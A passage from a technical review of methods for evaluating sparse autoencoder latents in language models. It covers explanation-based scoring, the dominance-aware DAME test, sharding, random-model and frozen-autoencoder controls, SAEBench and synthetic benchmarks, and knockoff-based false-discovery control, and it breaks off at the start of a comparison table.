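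Matching latents across seeds wouldn't settle this. If each run cut the circle into twelve equal pieces at arbitrary points, every latent would still be within 15° of a partner in any other run, so their cosine similarity would be about 0.97 or higher. A better test is whether the boundaries fall in the same places each time, and whether those places are the ends of months.

### Another definition of atoms and stability

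*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different standard, called Atom Theory. Atoms must have nearly perpendicular directions, and a few of them must be enough to reconstruct each of the model's representations. The paper turns these requirements into two scores. Faithfulness is the share of variance explained, R². Stability, q*, is roughly the share of units that remain distinguishable from one another when they occur in combinations. A dictionary can therefore be stable in this sense even if none of its latents reappear under another seed.

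They also object to measuring angles in the usual way. If one multiplies the model's final vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusts the unembedding matrix to compensate, the predictions stay the same but the angles between directions change. For example, stretching the triangle axis to twice its length lowers the cosine between "red" and "red triangle" from 0.71 to 0.45, and the pair no longer passes the 0.7 threshold. Hu and colleagues therefore use an inner product based on the atoms themselves, with the atoms as the columns of D:

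⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹v

The coordinates of hidden layers can probably be changed less freely than the argument implies, because normalisation steps such as RMSNorm depend on the vector's Euclidean length. The argument is still a good reason to compare firing patterns as well as directions, since changing the coordinates doesn't change when a latent fires.

| Candidate units | Faithfulness (R²) | Stability (q*) |
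|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Features from earlier methods | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Atoms identified by Hu and colleagues | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The atoms in the last row come from JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Hu and colleagues report that the method works only if the autoencoder is large enough for the amount of data, because more data contains more atoms.

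This makes the near-perfect scores hard to interpret. A dictionary with one latent for every training vector would be perfectly faithful and use a single latent per input. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many of the latents' directions might also be nearly perpendicular, so the dictionary could score well on stability without containing any reusable concepts. Hu and colleagues define atoms relative to a particular collection of representations, whereas Peng and colleagues treat them as fixed parts of the model. Training dictionaries on separate collections and matching their latents would show whether Hu and colleagues' atoms also fit Peng and colleagues' definition.

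## Scoring latents by how well an explanation predicts them

To find out what thousands of latents respond to, researchers usually have one language model write an explanation of each latent and a judge model test how well the explanation predicts the latent's activity. They call this procedure automated interpretability. The DeepMind team's case for penalising frequent latents and Levinson's case for a decomposability penalty both rest partly on scores from it.

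### From examples to a score

The procedure began with neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in three steps:

1. They collected the five excerpts of 64 tokens on which a neuron fired most strongly and converted its activation on each token to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. GPT-4 read the tokens with their numbers and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
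3. GPT-4 then saw only the description and some new excerpts, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

Researchers call the third step simulation. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, scored 0.8 or higher. OpenAI, which did the work, reports that average scores rise when a more capable model writes the explanations, so a low score can result from a weak explainer model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the most confident explanations have high error rates, and that the neurons have little or no causal role in how the model handles the concepts described.

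Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders. They recorded activity over 10 million tokens and showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 examples per latent, each 32 tokens long with the firing tokens marked. Drawing all the examples from the strongest activations tends to produce a concise explanation that misses the weaker cases, while drawing them evenly from every level of activation can produce one that is too broad to mean much.

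A sparse latent is off almost everywhere, so its activity varies mostly in whether it fires, not in how strongly. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier and test it in two main ways. In detection, the judge uses the explanation to predict which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its explanation is "the word 'bank'". The explanation would do well on fuzzing, but badly on detection if the test included passages about money that contain the word.

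Both tests are much faster than simulation, taking about 4 seconds for five examples compared with about 74. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimates that earlier methods cost about $200,000, and Zhang and Wang report that the new method costs about $1,300 for 1.5 million latents. Levinson uses "fuzzing" for a different test, in which a judge compares a real example with one whose most strongly activating tokens have been replaced with random ones, so the scores aren't comparable with those of Paulo and colleagues.

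The procedure works badly for some of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B. Paulo and colleagues expect it to do poorly on latents that are active over long contexts, because each example has only 32 tokens. The context-binding latents are active over long contexts. Other latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because no simple property of the input predicts when it fires. Alphabet latents may have the same problem.

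For such cases they propose intervention scoring, in which the model generates text with and without the latent turned up. The score is how much more probability a judge assigns to the explanation after reading the altered text than after reading the unaltered text.

### Latents that are almost never or almost always on

A yes-or-no test needs examples of both answers, and Zhang and Wang point out that a random sample may not contain them. If a latent fires on 0.01% of tokens, there is a 99% chance that it fires on none of 100 random tokens. A judge who always answers "no" then gets a perfect score, whatever the explanation. An explanation of the Socrates and Los Angeles latent that left out Los Angeles would pass. Likewise, if a latent fires on 99.9% of tokens, there is about a 90% chance that it fires on all 100, and a judge who always answers "yes" then gets a perfect score.

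Detection runs out of negative examples at much lower densities, because a single firing makes the whole passage positive. If firings were independent, a latent with a density of 10% would never fire in only 3% of 32-token passages, and one with a density of 30% would never fire in about one in 90,000. Real firings cluster, so the true fractions are probably higher, but the passages in which a dense latent never fires may be unusual texts.

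Researchers rarely use a purely random sample. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) tests each latent on 50 passages that activate it and 50 that don't. A balanced sample like this solves the problem for rare latents but hides false alarms. Suppose a latent fires on 0.01% of tokens, and an explanation correctly predicts every firing but also wrongly predicts one on 1% of the other tokens. The explanation's accuracy on a balanced test is 99.5%, but on a million tokens of ordinary text it predicts about 10,100 firings, of which only 100 are real.

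Explanations that are too broad benefit most from this. Gao and colleagues made a related complaint about simulation. In their example, a latent fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation "stop" scores well because it covers every real firing.

Predicting a number from 0 to 10 is more demanding than predicting yes or no, but it is sensitive to outliers. If the strongest activation is 100 and all the others lie between 1 and 4, those others round to 0.

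### Five criteria for a dictionary

Zhang and Wang argue that researchers have collected measures of quality without saying what a dictionary is for. They think its latents should be the basic units of an explanation, so that a person can assign each latent credit for a prediction. They call such a dictionary an atomic interpretable unit basis. They derive five criteria for it, starting from a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail.

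| Criterion | Requirement | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No concept has more than one latent | Number of latent pairs with similar decoder directions |
| Completeness | Every concept has a latent | Reconstruction error |
| Monosemanticity | No latent covers more than one concept | How well explanations predict activity |
| No dead units | Every latent has a concept | Share of latents that never or almost never fire |
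| Per-input sparsity | Few latents are active on one input | L0 |

The first four follow from requiring a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. The fifth comes from the limits of human readers, who couldn't use an explanation with a thousand terms even if every term were clear.

In real dictionaries, there seems to be a tradeoff between completeness and interpretability. Across 246 autoencoders from SAEBench, those with better completeness scores tended to have lower interpretability scores. The rank correlation was −0.66 overall and −0.88 among dictionaries with 4,096 latents.

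The five criteria don't identify an atomic dictionary, meaning one whose latents can't be broken down into others. The smaller dictionary for the coloured drawings meets all five if the chosen concepts are colours and shapes, and the larger one does if they are combinations such as "red triangle" and "green square". Someone therefore has to choose the atoms before using the criteria to test for them.

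### Dominance and density

The frequency-weighted score from DeepMind gives more weight to latents that fire often. Zhang and Wang also take into account how strongly latents fire. The dominance of latent i on input x is its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) / (z₁(x) + z₂(x) + … + zₘ(x))

Mean dominance is the average of this share over all inputs, including those on which the latent is off.

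A dense latent is not necessarily dominant. If a latent fires on 30% of tokens and supplies 1% of the activation when it fires, its mean dominance is 0.3%. A latent that fires on 2% of tokens but supplies 40% of the activation when it fires has a mean dominance of 0.8%. The second latent is sparse by the 10% convention but has more than twice the mean dominance of the first.

In the median autoencoder of Zhang and Wang's survey, the ten most frequently firing latents supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some autoencoders they supply more than 30%. Sparser autoencoders often have higher dominance, so Zhang and Wang ask whether stronger sparsity separates concepts or just concentrates activity in fewer latents. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because a latent that fires on every token, as strongly as the others, has a share of 1% when 100 latents are active and 10% when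 ten are. Some of the evidence is also weak. In GPT-2 small, 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture show the trend, but each correlation uses only three autoencoders.

Dominance also doesn't measure a latent's effect on the language model. It counts all of a latent's activation, even where another latent's output cancels much of its own, as with the partly aligned latents that Delisle and Tan found.

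The survey also found latents far denser than those in Gemma 2 2B. At least half of the standard autoencoders with an L1 penalty had a latent that fired on at least about 99% of inputs. In one JumpReLU autoencoder for Pythia, 10% of latents fired more than 90% of the time. The survey's L1 autoencoders would therefore be a good place to test Dorrell's prediction about latents that are never off together.

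### Asking a judge to rank three examples

Zhang and Wang's test is called DAME, for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation. For each autoencoder, it works as follows:

1. Record the latents' activity on a sample of text, typically 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens. Drop any latent that fires in fewer than 80 sequences, sort the rest into quartiles by mean dominance, and pick 20 latents from each quartile.
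2. For each latent, show a language model the 20 sequences with the strongest activations and ask for an explanation of at most 15 words. The model sees which token activated the latent most, but not how strongly.
3. Give a judge the explanation and three new sequences, one from each of three groups with high, medium and low activation. The judge ranks them by how strongly it expects the latent to fire.
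4. Repeat this for 20 sets of three. The latent's score is the share that the judge puts in exactly the right order.

Three examples can be ordered in six ways, so guessing gives a score of about 17%. A judge who always recognises the weakest example and guesses the order of the other two gets 50%.

DAME uses the same kind of question for every latent it tests, whatever the latent's density, which removes the problem of one-sided samples. But it achieves this partly by leaving out rare latents. With the typical settings, it tests only latents that fire on at least 0.3% of tokens. The latent for Socrates and Los Angeles would fire two or three times in the whole sample, so DAME would not test it.

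To check the scoring rule, Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial latents with known behaviour. Each fired strongly in one kind of situation, moderately in another, and not at all in a third. They wrote one correct explanation for each latent and one that swapped the strong and moderate cases. DAME gave the correct explanation a higher score for all 80. Predicting strength on a fixed scale did so for 67, and the on/off methods did so for at most 22.

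The on/off methods had little chance of doing well, because both explanations agree about when the latent fires. If a tie counts as half a win, the three methods scored the correct explanation higher 58%, 31% and 24% of the time, so two of them scored the wrong one higher more often. The check shows that DAME can detect mistakes about how strongly a latent fires, but not whether it can detect a latent that mixes two concepts, because both explanations named the same triggers.

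### Dominant latents score slightly lower

Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 autoencoders, most of them for models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and sampled over 28,000 latents. Latents in the top quartile of dominance scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The top quartile did worse in 65.2% of the autoencoders, compared with the half or so we would expect if dominance made no difference.

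The table compares the architectures. P-anneal is a variant of the L1 autoencoder whose penalty gradually changes to resemble a count of active latents. The last column gives the median L0 as a percentage of the number of activation dimensions.

| Architecture | Score of the top quartile | Difference from the rest (points) | L0 relative to dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 | 5% |
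| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 | 5% |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 | 21% |
| ReLU with L1 | 60.5% | −1.1 | 33% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 | 53% |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 | 127% |

The differences for JumpReLU and Gated are not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that these autoencoders have too many active latents, leaving each with little dominance. The typical Gated autoencoder has more active latents per input than the activation vector has dimensions, so it is hardly sparse. They also trained autoencoders on artificial data with 128 known concepts, where they could control sparsity better. All 15 JumpReLU autoencoders trained on this data showed a significant deficit, which supports this explanation, but only 3 of the 15 Gated ones did.

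The average gap of 2.3 points is small, about a twentieth of what the explanations add to the 17% that guessing would achieve. It also varies between models. For the autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, the top quartile scored 2.7 points higher than the rest. For larger Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, only 42%, 50% and 42% of the autoencoders showed a deficit, no more than chance would produce. These were BatchTopK autoencoders, the type with the largest deficit in the main survey. For Gemma 2 9B, 75% showed a deficit.

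The size of the gap also depends heavily on the models that write and judge the explanations. The main survey used Mistral 7B, a small open model, for both. Zhang and Wang repeated the test on six autoencoders with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, in either role or both. The average gap was 11.3 points with Mistral in both roles and 18.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol in both, but only 3 to 4 when one model wrote the explanations and the other judged them. The gap was in the same direction every time, so a weak judge is probably not the cause, but its exact size deserves little weight.

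The dominant latents still scored lower with longer explanations. On 28 autoencoders, the gap was 4.5 points with a limit of 15 words, 4.1 with 30 and 4.8 with 60. But Mistral often exceeded the limits, averaging 23 words when the limit was 15.

Dominant latents also tend to fire more often, so density could explain the deficit. The questions may be harder for frequent latents because the high and medium groups appear to consist of the sequences ranked 21 to 40 and 41 to 60 by activation. For a latent that fires in 1,500 sequences, both groups are near the very top of its range and may be hard to tell apart, whereas they are much further apart within the range of a latent that fires in only 80.

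To rule this out, Zhang and Wang paired each dominant latent with a less dominant one from the same autoencoder whose firing frequency was within 10 percentile points. They found partners for about 70% of the dominant latents. The gap was 1.6 points before matching, 2.1 after, and 2.5 with a stricter limit of 5 percentile points, so density doesn't explain the deficit. The paired latents could still differ in other ways, such as whether they track grammar or subject matter.

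A low DAME score may also mean something other than mixed concepts. On two autoencoders where dominant latents scored 11.8 and 9.5 points lower on DAME, an on/off test of the same latents showed no deficit. Zhang and Wang take this to mean that on/off tests miss the problem. It could also mean that explanations are as good at predicting when dominant latents fire as they are for other latents, and worse only at predicting how strongly. One dominant latent scored 0 even though Mistral's description of it, detecting XML tags and attributes such as "minOccurs", sounds like a coherent concept.

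The concepts in the artificial data are known, so latents can be tested without a judge. One score measures how well a latent fires only when one particular concept is present, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 210 autoencoders, dominant latents scored about 0.09 and the rest about 0.11, so neither group comes close to matching the concepts. In a separate analysis of 105 of these autoencoders, the correlation between a latent's activity and its best-matching single concept was higher for dominant latents (0.45) than for the others (0.27). Dominant latents' activity correlated even more strongly with the presence of either of two concepts (0.62), but only weakly with the presence of both (0.14). This suggests that dominant latents in these autoencoders are more often mixtures like "Socrates or Los Angeles" than compounds like "red triangle".

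### One direction shared among several latents

Dominant latents also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang link two latents if their decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, a latent in the top quartile has 1.64 times as many links as the average active latent. The 0.7 threshold is loose enough to match "red" with "red triangle", but across about 95,000 pairs, latents with more similar directions tended to have more similar explanations.

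Some linked latents rarely fire together. Zhang and Wang use the term sharding for latents that write nearly the same direction but have different encoder directions and fire in different contexts. They imagine a dictionary in which one latent writes the colour direction in some contexts and another writes it in others. Only one of them fires at a time, so L0 stays low and no latent is dead, but anyone tracing a prediction back to its causes would find a latent for colour in a particular context rather than one for colour in general.

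The real example is a pair of latents from a TopK autoencoder for Pythia 160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and their encoder directions 0.21. In 192 texts, they fired 316 and 57 times, and seven times together. That is more than chance would produce, which is fewer than one joint firing if every text had the full 128 tokens.

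Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the model's activations at the end of 18 short prompts, such as "The committee's primary", where neither latent was active. Both directions made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising its score by an average of 0.56 and 0.61, compared with about 0.11 for unrelated latents with similar firing rates. The two latents therefore have a similar effect on the model, at least for this word, which the researchers chose after some exploration.

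It is less clear that the pair illustrates a new kind of failure. In the imagined colour example, the contexts have nothing to do with colour. But articles and possessives are two kinds of determiner, so these latents could equally be ordinary feature splitting. The same applies to another pair, in which one latent fires on "they" and the other on "he" and "she".

Absorption requires a latent for the general concept, but sharding does not. Zhang and Wang also associate absorption with one latent firing mostly on tokens where the other fires. That fits partial absorption at best, because in full absorption the two latents never fire on the same token. If the two concepts have equal strength, the latents' decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71, so the pair could be mistaken for sharding. To tell absorption from sharding, researchers need to know which concept each latent was supposed to cover,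 as they do for first letters.

Sparse latents fire on separate tokens by default, so how often they do so is also uninformative without a comparison. The table compares the firing patterns of linked pairs with those of pairs with a cosine below 0.3, matched for how often they fire.

| Firing pattern | Linked pairs | Pairs with dissimilar directions |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate | 21.6% | 80.0% |
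| One largely inside the other | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| Nearly identical | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 34.9% | 16.7% |

Linked pairs are much less likely to fire separately than unrelated pairs. When Zhang and Wang also required clearly different encoder directions, about 3% of linked pairs qualified as possible sharding.

The DeepMind penalty on frequent latents might encourage sharding. Splitting a dense latent into rarer ones with the same decoder direction would raise the number of links, so an easy way to check would be to count links in dictionaries trained with and without the penalty.

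### Why predictable latents need not be atomic

An explanation score measures how much better the judge predicts a latent's activity with the explanation than without it. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a positive result on DAME or any other test doesn't prove that a latent is monosemantic, because the score doesn't count concepts. A latent that responds to five unrelated things can score well if its explanation lists all five. DAME limits the length of explanations to discourage such lists.

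This doesn't always work. Suppose the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles fired often enough to qualify for DAME, strongly on Socrates and weakly on Los Angeles. The 20 strongest sequences would all be about Socrates, so the explanation would mention only him. In each question, the high and medium examples would also be about Socrates, and the low one would be about Los Angeles or something else. The judge would correctly rank the low example last, so leaving Los Angeles out of the explanation wouldn't lower the score. If the latent fired equally strongly on both, the explanation "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would fit within 15 words.

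Levinson argues that blended latents should score poorly on fuzzing because no coherent description would predict their activity. But in Levinson's results, the latent that covers both senses of "too" scored higher than either of the latents that separate them. Although that latent blends two meanings, "the word 'too'" is a short and accurate description of it.

Compounds are even harder to detect this way, since they have only one meaning. "Red triangles" predicts the red-triangle latent perfectly, just as "red things" predicts the red latent, so both dictionaries for the coloured drawings would get perfect on/off scores. To find out that "red triangle" has parts, researchers have to compare the latent with others, for example by decomposing its decoder direction.

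## Tests against random models and known concepts

If autoencoders score as well on a language model that has learned nothing as on a trained one, a good score is not evidence that they have found something the trained model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training TopK autoencoders on language models with random weights.

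### Language models that learned nothing

They used models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token) left in place
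- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so the same word never looked the same twice

In Pythia 6.9B, fuzzing scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random models' reconstruction quality was also closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Explanation scores differed more between trained and random models at the smallest model sizes, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

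The latents of trained and random models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but it tended to be lower in random models and did not rise in this way, because their latents fired on one or a few specific tokens. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the control also had consistently high entropy.

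Heap and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Text may already have a sparse structure, since most words are rare, and random layers may largely preserve it. Alternatively, random layers may amplify sparse structure, or even create it from dense input. Under either explanation, a latent for the word "short" can be monosemantic and easy to predict even if the language model has learned nothing about the word.

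Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check with SAEBench on Pythia 1B and got a more reassuring result. Autoencoders for the trained model generally scored significantly higher than those for a random model, except on targeted probe perturbation. However, a trained model represents professions and languages better than a random one does, so even a mediocre autoencoder would score higher on it. Some of the difference therefore reflects the language model rather than the autoencoder.

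### Tests that start from a known concept

Four of the SAEBench tests start from concepts that people have labeled in advance.

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. Researchers rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the concept, keep the top k, and train a simple classifier on them. Karvonen and colleagues mostly use k = 1. As a baseline, a classifier using the best single dimension of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream at layer 12 is 65% accurate.

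**Spurious correlation removal** (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one version, its training texts are biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. Researchers find the latents that contribute most to recognising gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

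If accuracy rises from 65% to 75% and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 0.33.

**Targeted probe perturbation** (TPP) extends this idea to several classes, such as a list of professions. Each class has its own classifier. Researchers zero the latents most relevant to one class and compare the damage:

score = average drop for the class's own classifier − average drop for the other classifiers

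**RAVEL** tests features by changing the language model's output. Given activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", researchers train a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of "cause" (how often the target attribute changes) and "isolation" (how often the other attributes stay the same). An edit that does nothing scores 0.5 (cause 0, isolation 1), so RAVEL scores are best read as distances from 0.5.

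| Test | What researchers change | What should stay the same | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Nothing; they read the concept from k latents | Not applicable | Missing or scattered concepts |
| SCR | Latents for the unwanted concept | The wanted concept | Duplicated or blended latents |
| TPP | Latents for one class | Accuracy on the other classes | Duplicated or blended latents |
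| RAVEL | One attribute of an entity | Its other attributes | Blended latents |

SCR and TPP reveal duplicate latents because these tests zero a fixed number of latents. If thirty latents encode gender and the researchers zero ten, the classifier can still use the other twenty. The tests also reveal blended latents, because zeroing them damages information about other concepts that should have been left intact.

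### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Another kind of control keeps the trained language model and makes part of the autoencoder random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried three versions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains only the encoder. The second fixes the encoder directions and trains the decoder and the thresholds. The third trains the decoder directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

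The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

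Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). I think this conclusion is too strong, because the probing and RAVEL figures come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines does well on all three measures. The frozen-decoder baseline's RAVEL score is barely above 0.5, the score for an edit with no effect. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, trained autoencoders scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52, so the comparison there is weak evidence about either.

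The nearly frozen decoder is also not completely random, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these directions have almost no chance of aligning exactly with a given feature, but partial alignment can be enough. For example, latent 1085 supplied the "starts with S" signal for "short" even though its cosine with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12.

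Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent fires, which is all that explanation scores and probing measure, so the frozen encoder is a better control for those two tests. With BatchTopK, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had explanation scores above 0.7, and its accuracy on one-latent probing (64%) is no better than the 65% from a single position in the residual stream. Scores on these tests do improve with learning, but full training raises one-latent probing accuracy by only about 8 points, which is worryingly little.

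### Artificial data with known features

On artificial data, researchers can compare latents directly with the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct size and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 (counting cosines above 0.8), yet it explained about 67% of the variance, as did the two other types tested, JumpReLU and Matryoshka.

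When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types of autoencoder recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. The recovery rates look worse than they are because they count every feature equally, however rarely it fires. At the frequencies used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%.

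No feature in that data was dense, since the most common one was active on about 6% of inputs. *SynthSAEBench* is closer to the cases in this report. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with densities of up to 40%. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can be active only with its parent. The dictionaries have 4,096 latents, so they can't represent every feature. Latents from Matryoshka autoencoders were the best at detecting their matching features, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97, so better detection was possible.

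Reconstruction quality was again a poor indicator of whether latents matched the true features. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which pick latents one at a time to fit what earlier picks left unexplained, reconstructed best but matched the true features poorly. When the researchers increased the overlap between features by using fewer dimensions, these autoencoders explained more of the variance, but their latents got worse.

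The ranking of architectures is less settled than either study suggests. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four architectures on the *SynthSAEBench* data and found that TopK matched the true features best and Matryoshka worst. *SynthSAEBench* did not include TopK, and the two studies used different training settings and different measures of recovery. But their results differ on whether Matryoshka beats BatchTopK, which suggests that training details matter a lot.

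On real activations, the frozen versions of TopK did about as well as the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the artificial data. This doesn't follow, because tests that can't confirm that an autoencoder has found real features also can't show that TopK has missed them.

### Testing the tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same artificial data to check the SAEBench tests. A test that measures quality should give higher scores to autoencoders whose latents are closer to the true features. The table gives the rank correlation between test scores and true quality across 35 autoencoders. The settings in the table are the number of latents that the probe uses or that the researchers set to zero.

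| Test | Settings | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones even when it zeroed ten latents, a setting at which it looks acceptable. This is probably because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for the unwanted concept, so the other nine that the test zeroes represent something else. If so, SCR penalises the one-to-one match between latents and concepts that it is supposed to reward.

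On Gemma 2 2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell as training went on, which would mean training makes autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends against using either test. RAVEL and explanation scores need a real language model or real text, so the artificial data can't validate them.

Scores also vary by chance, so Chanin scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds to work out how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For one-latent probing on SAEBench's original five datasets, they must differ by 0.035, slightly more than the gap between the fully trained and frozen-decoder autoencoders above, although averaging over three runs reduces the difference needed. For a newer version with 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 is enough. This version was the most reliable test in the audit, but it still did not separate variants of the same architecture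 well.

### Rankings that move with L0

The best autoencoder depends on the test, partly because scores on different tests are best at different values of L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanation scores are often better at low L0, while TPP and RAVEL scores are best above 400. Sparse probing and SCR scores tend to be best in between. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for the same layer of Gemma.

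The disagreement remains when the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, as it did for the first-letter latents. Chanin found that decoder directions stayed close to the true features at high L0, but in most architectures the latents fired less accurately once L0 passed an optimum.

Architectures rank differently on reconstruction than on the task-based tests. At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka came fifth of seven types on reconstruction, but it had low absorption and scored at or near the top on RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. SCR and TPP failed Chanin's audit, so the remaining evidence for Matryoshka comes from absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and *SynthSAEBench*. Its lead on SCR also didn't appear in the smaller Pythia 160M.

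Larger dictionaries have a similar effect. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and explanation scores but made absorption worse for nearly every type of autoencoder. Even on a single test, how the types rank can depend on how they were trained. In the first release of SAEBench, autoencoders with an L1 penalty had relatively little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, these autoencoders had the most. The earlier result seems to have come from dead latents.

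### Controlling false discoveries

In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,600 as related to a concept even if none were. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method.

The method gives every latent an artificial twin. The twins correlate with each other and with the real latents as the originals would, but they carry no information about the label beyond what the real latents already contain. A classifier then learns to predict the label from latents and twins together, and each latent gets a score:

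W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its twin|

If a latent is irrelevant, its twin is equally likely to get the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with a W of −t or less therefore estimates how many of those at t or more are there by luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at 10%, researchers choose the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

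Enkhbayar applied this method to an autoencoder for layer 3 of Pythia 70M, using 4,096 movie-review texts labeled positive or negative. The method needs more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. The method selected 129 of them.

Seven of the ten highest-scoring latents fire on more than half of the texts, which is slight evidence that frequent latents can carry information about a specific task. But keeping the most active latents already favors frequent ones, and a latent that fires at least once in half of all texts may still be inactive on most tokens.

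Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% of latents as noise or spurious correlations, but they may represent things unrelated to sentiment, such as dates. Enkhbayar also treats the most negative scores as a sign of misleading latents, although the method produces some negative scores by chance. The 10% guarantee is approximate because the twins come from a normal distribution, whereas real latents are never negative and are often exactly zero.

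Knockoffs also test whether a latent adds information that the other latents lack. If a dictionary has two near-copies of a sentiment latent, neither adds much information beyond the other, and the method could miss both.

### Three latents compared

The tests respond differently to the kinds of latent described in earlier sections. The table below predicts their responses in three cases: a dense latent that fires in the first half of every sentence, a "starts with S" latent that misses 5% of S words because of absorption, and an Einstein latent in a dictionary with no separate latents for his profession or nationality. The predictions come from reasoning, not measurements, and assume that each latent has a suitable label.

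| Test | Dense position latent | Absorbed letter latent | Einstein latent |
|---|---|---|---|
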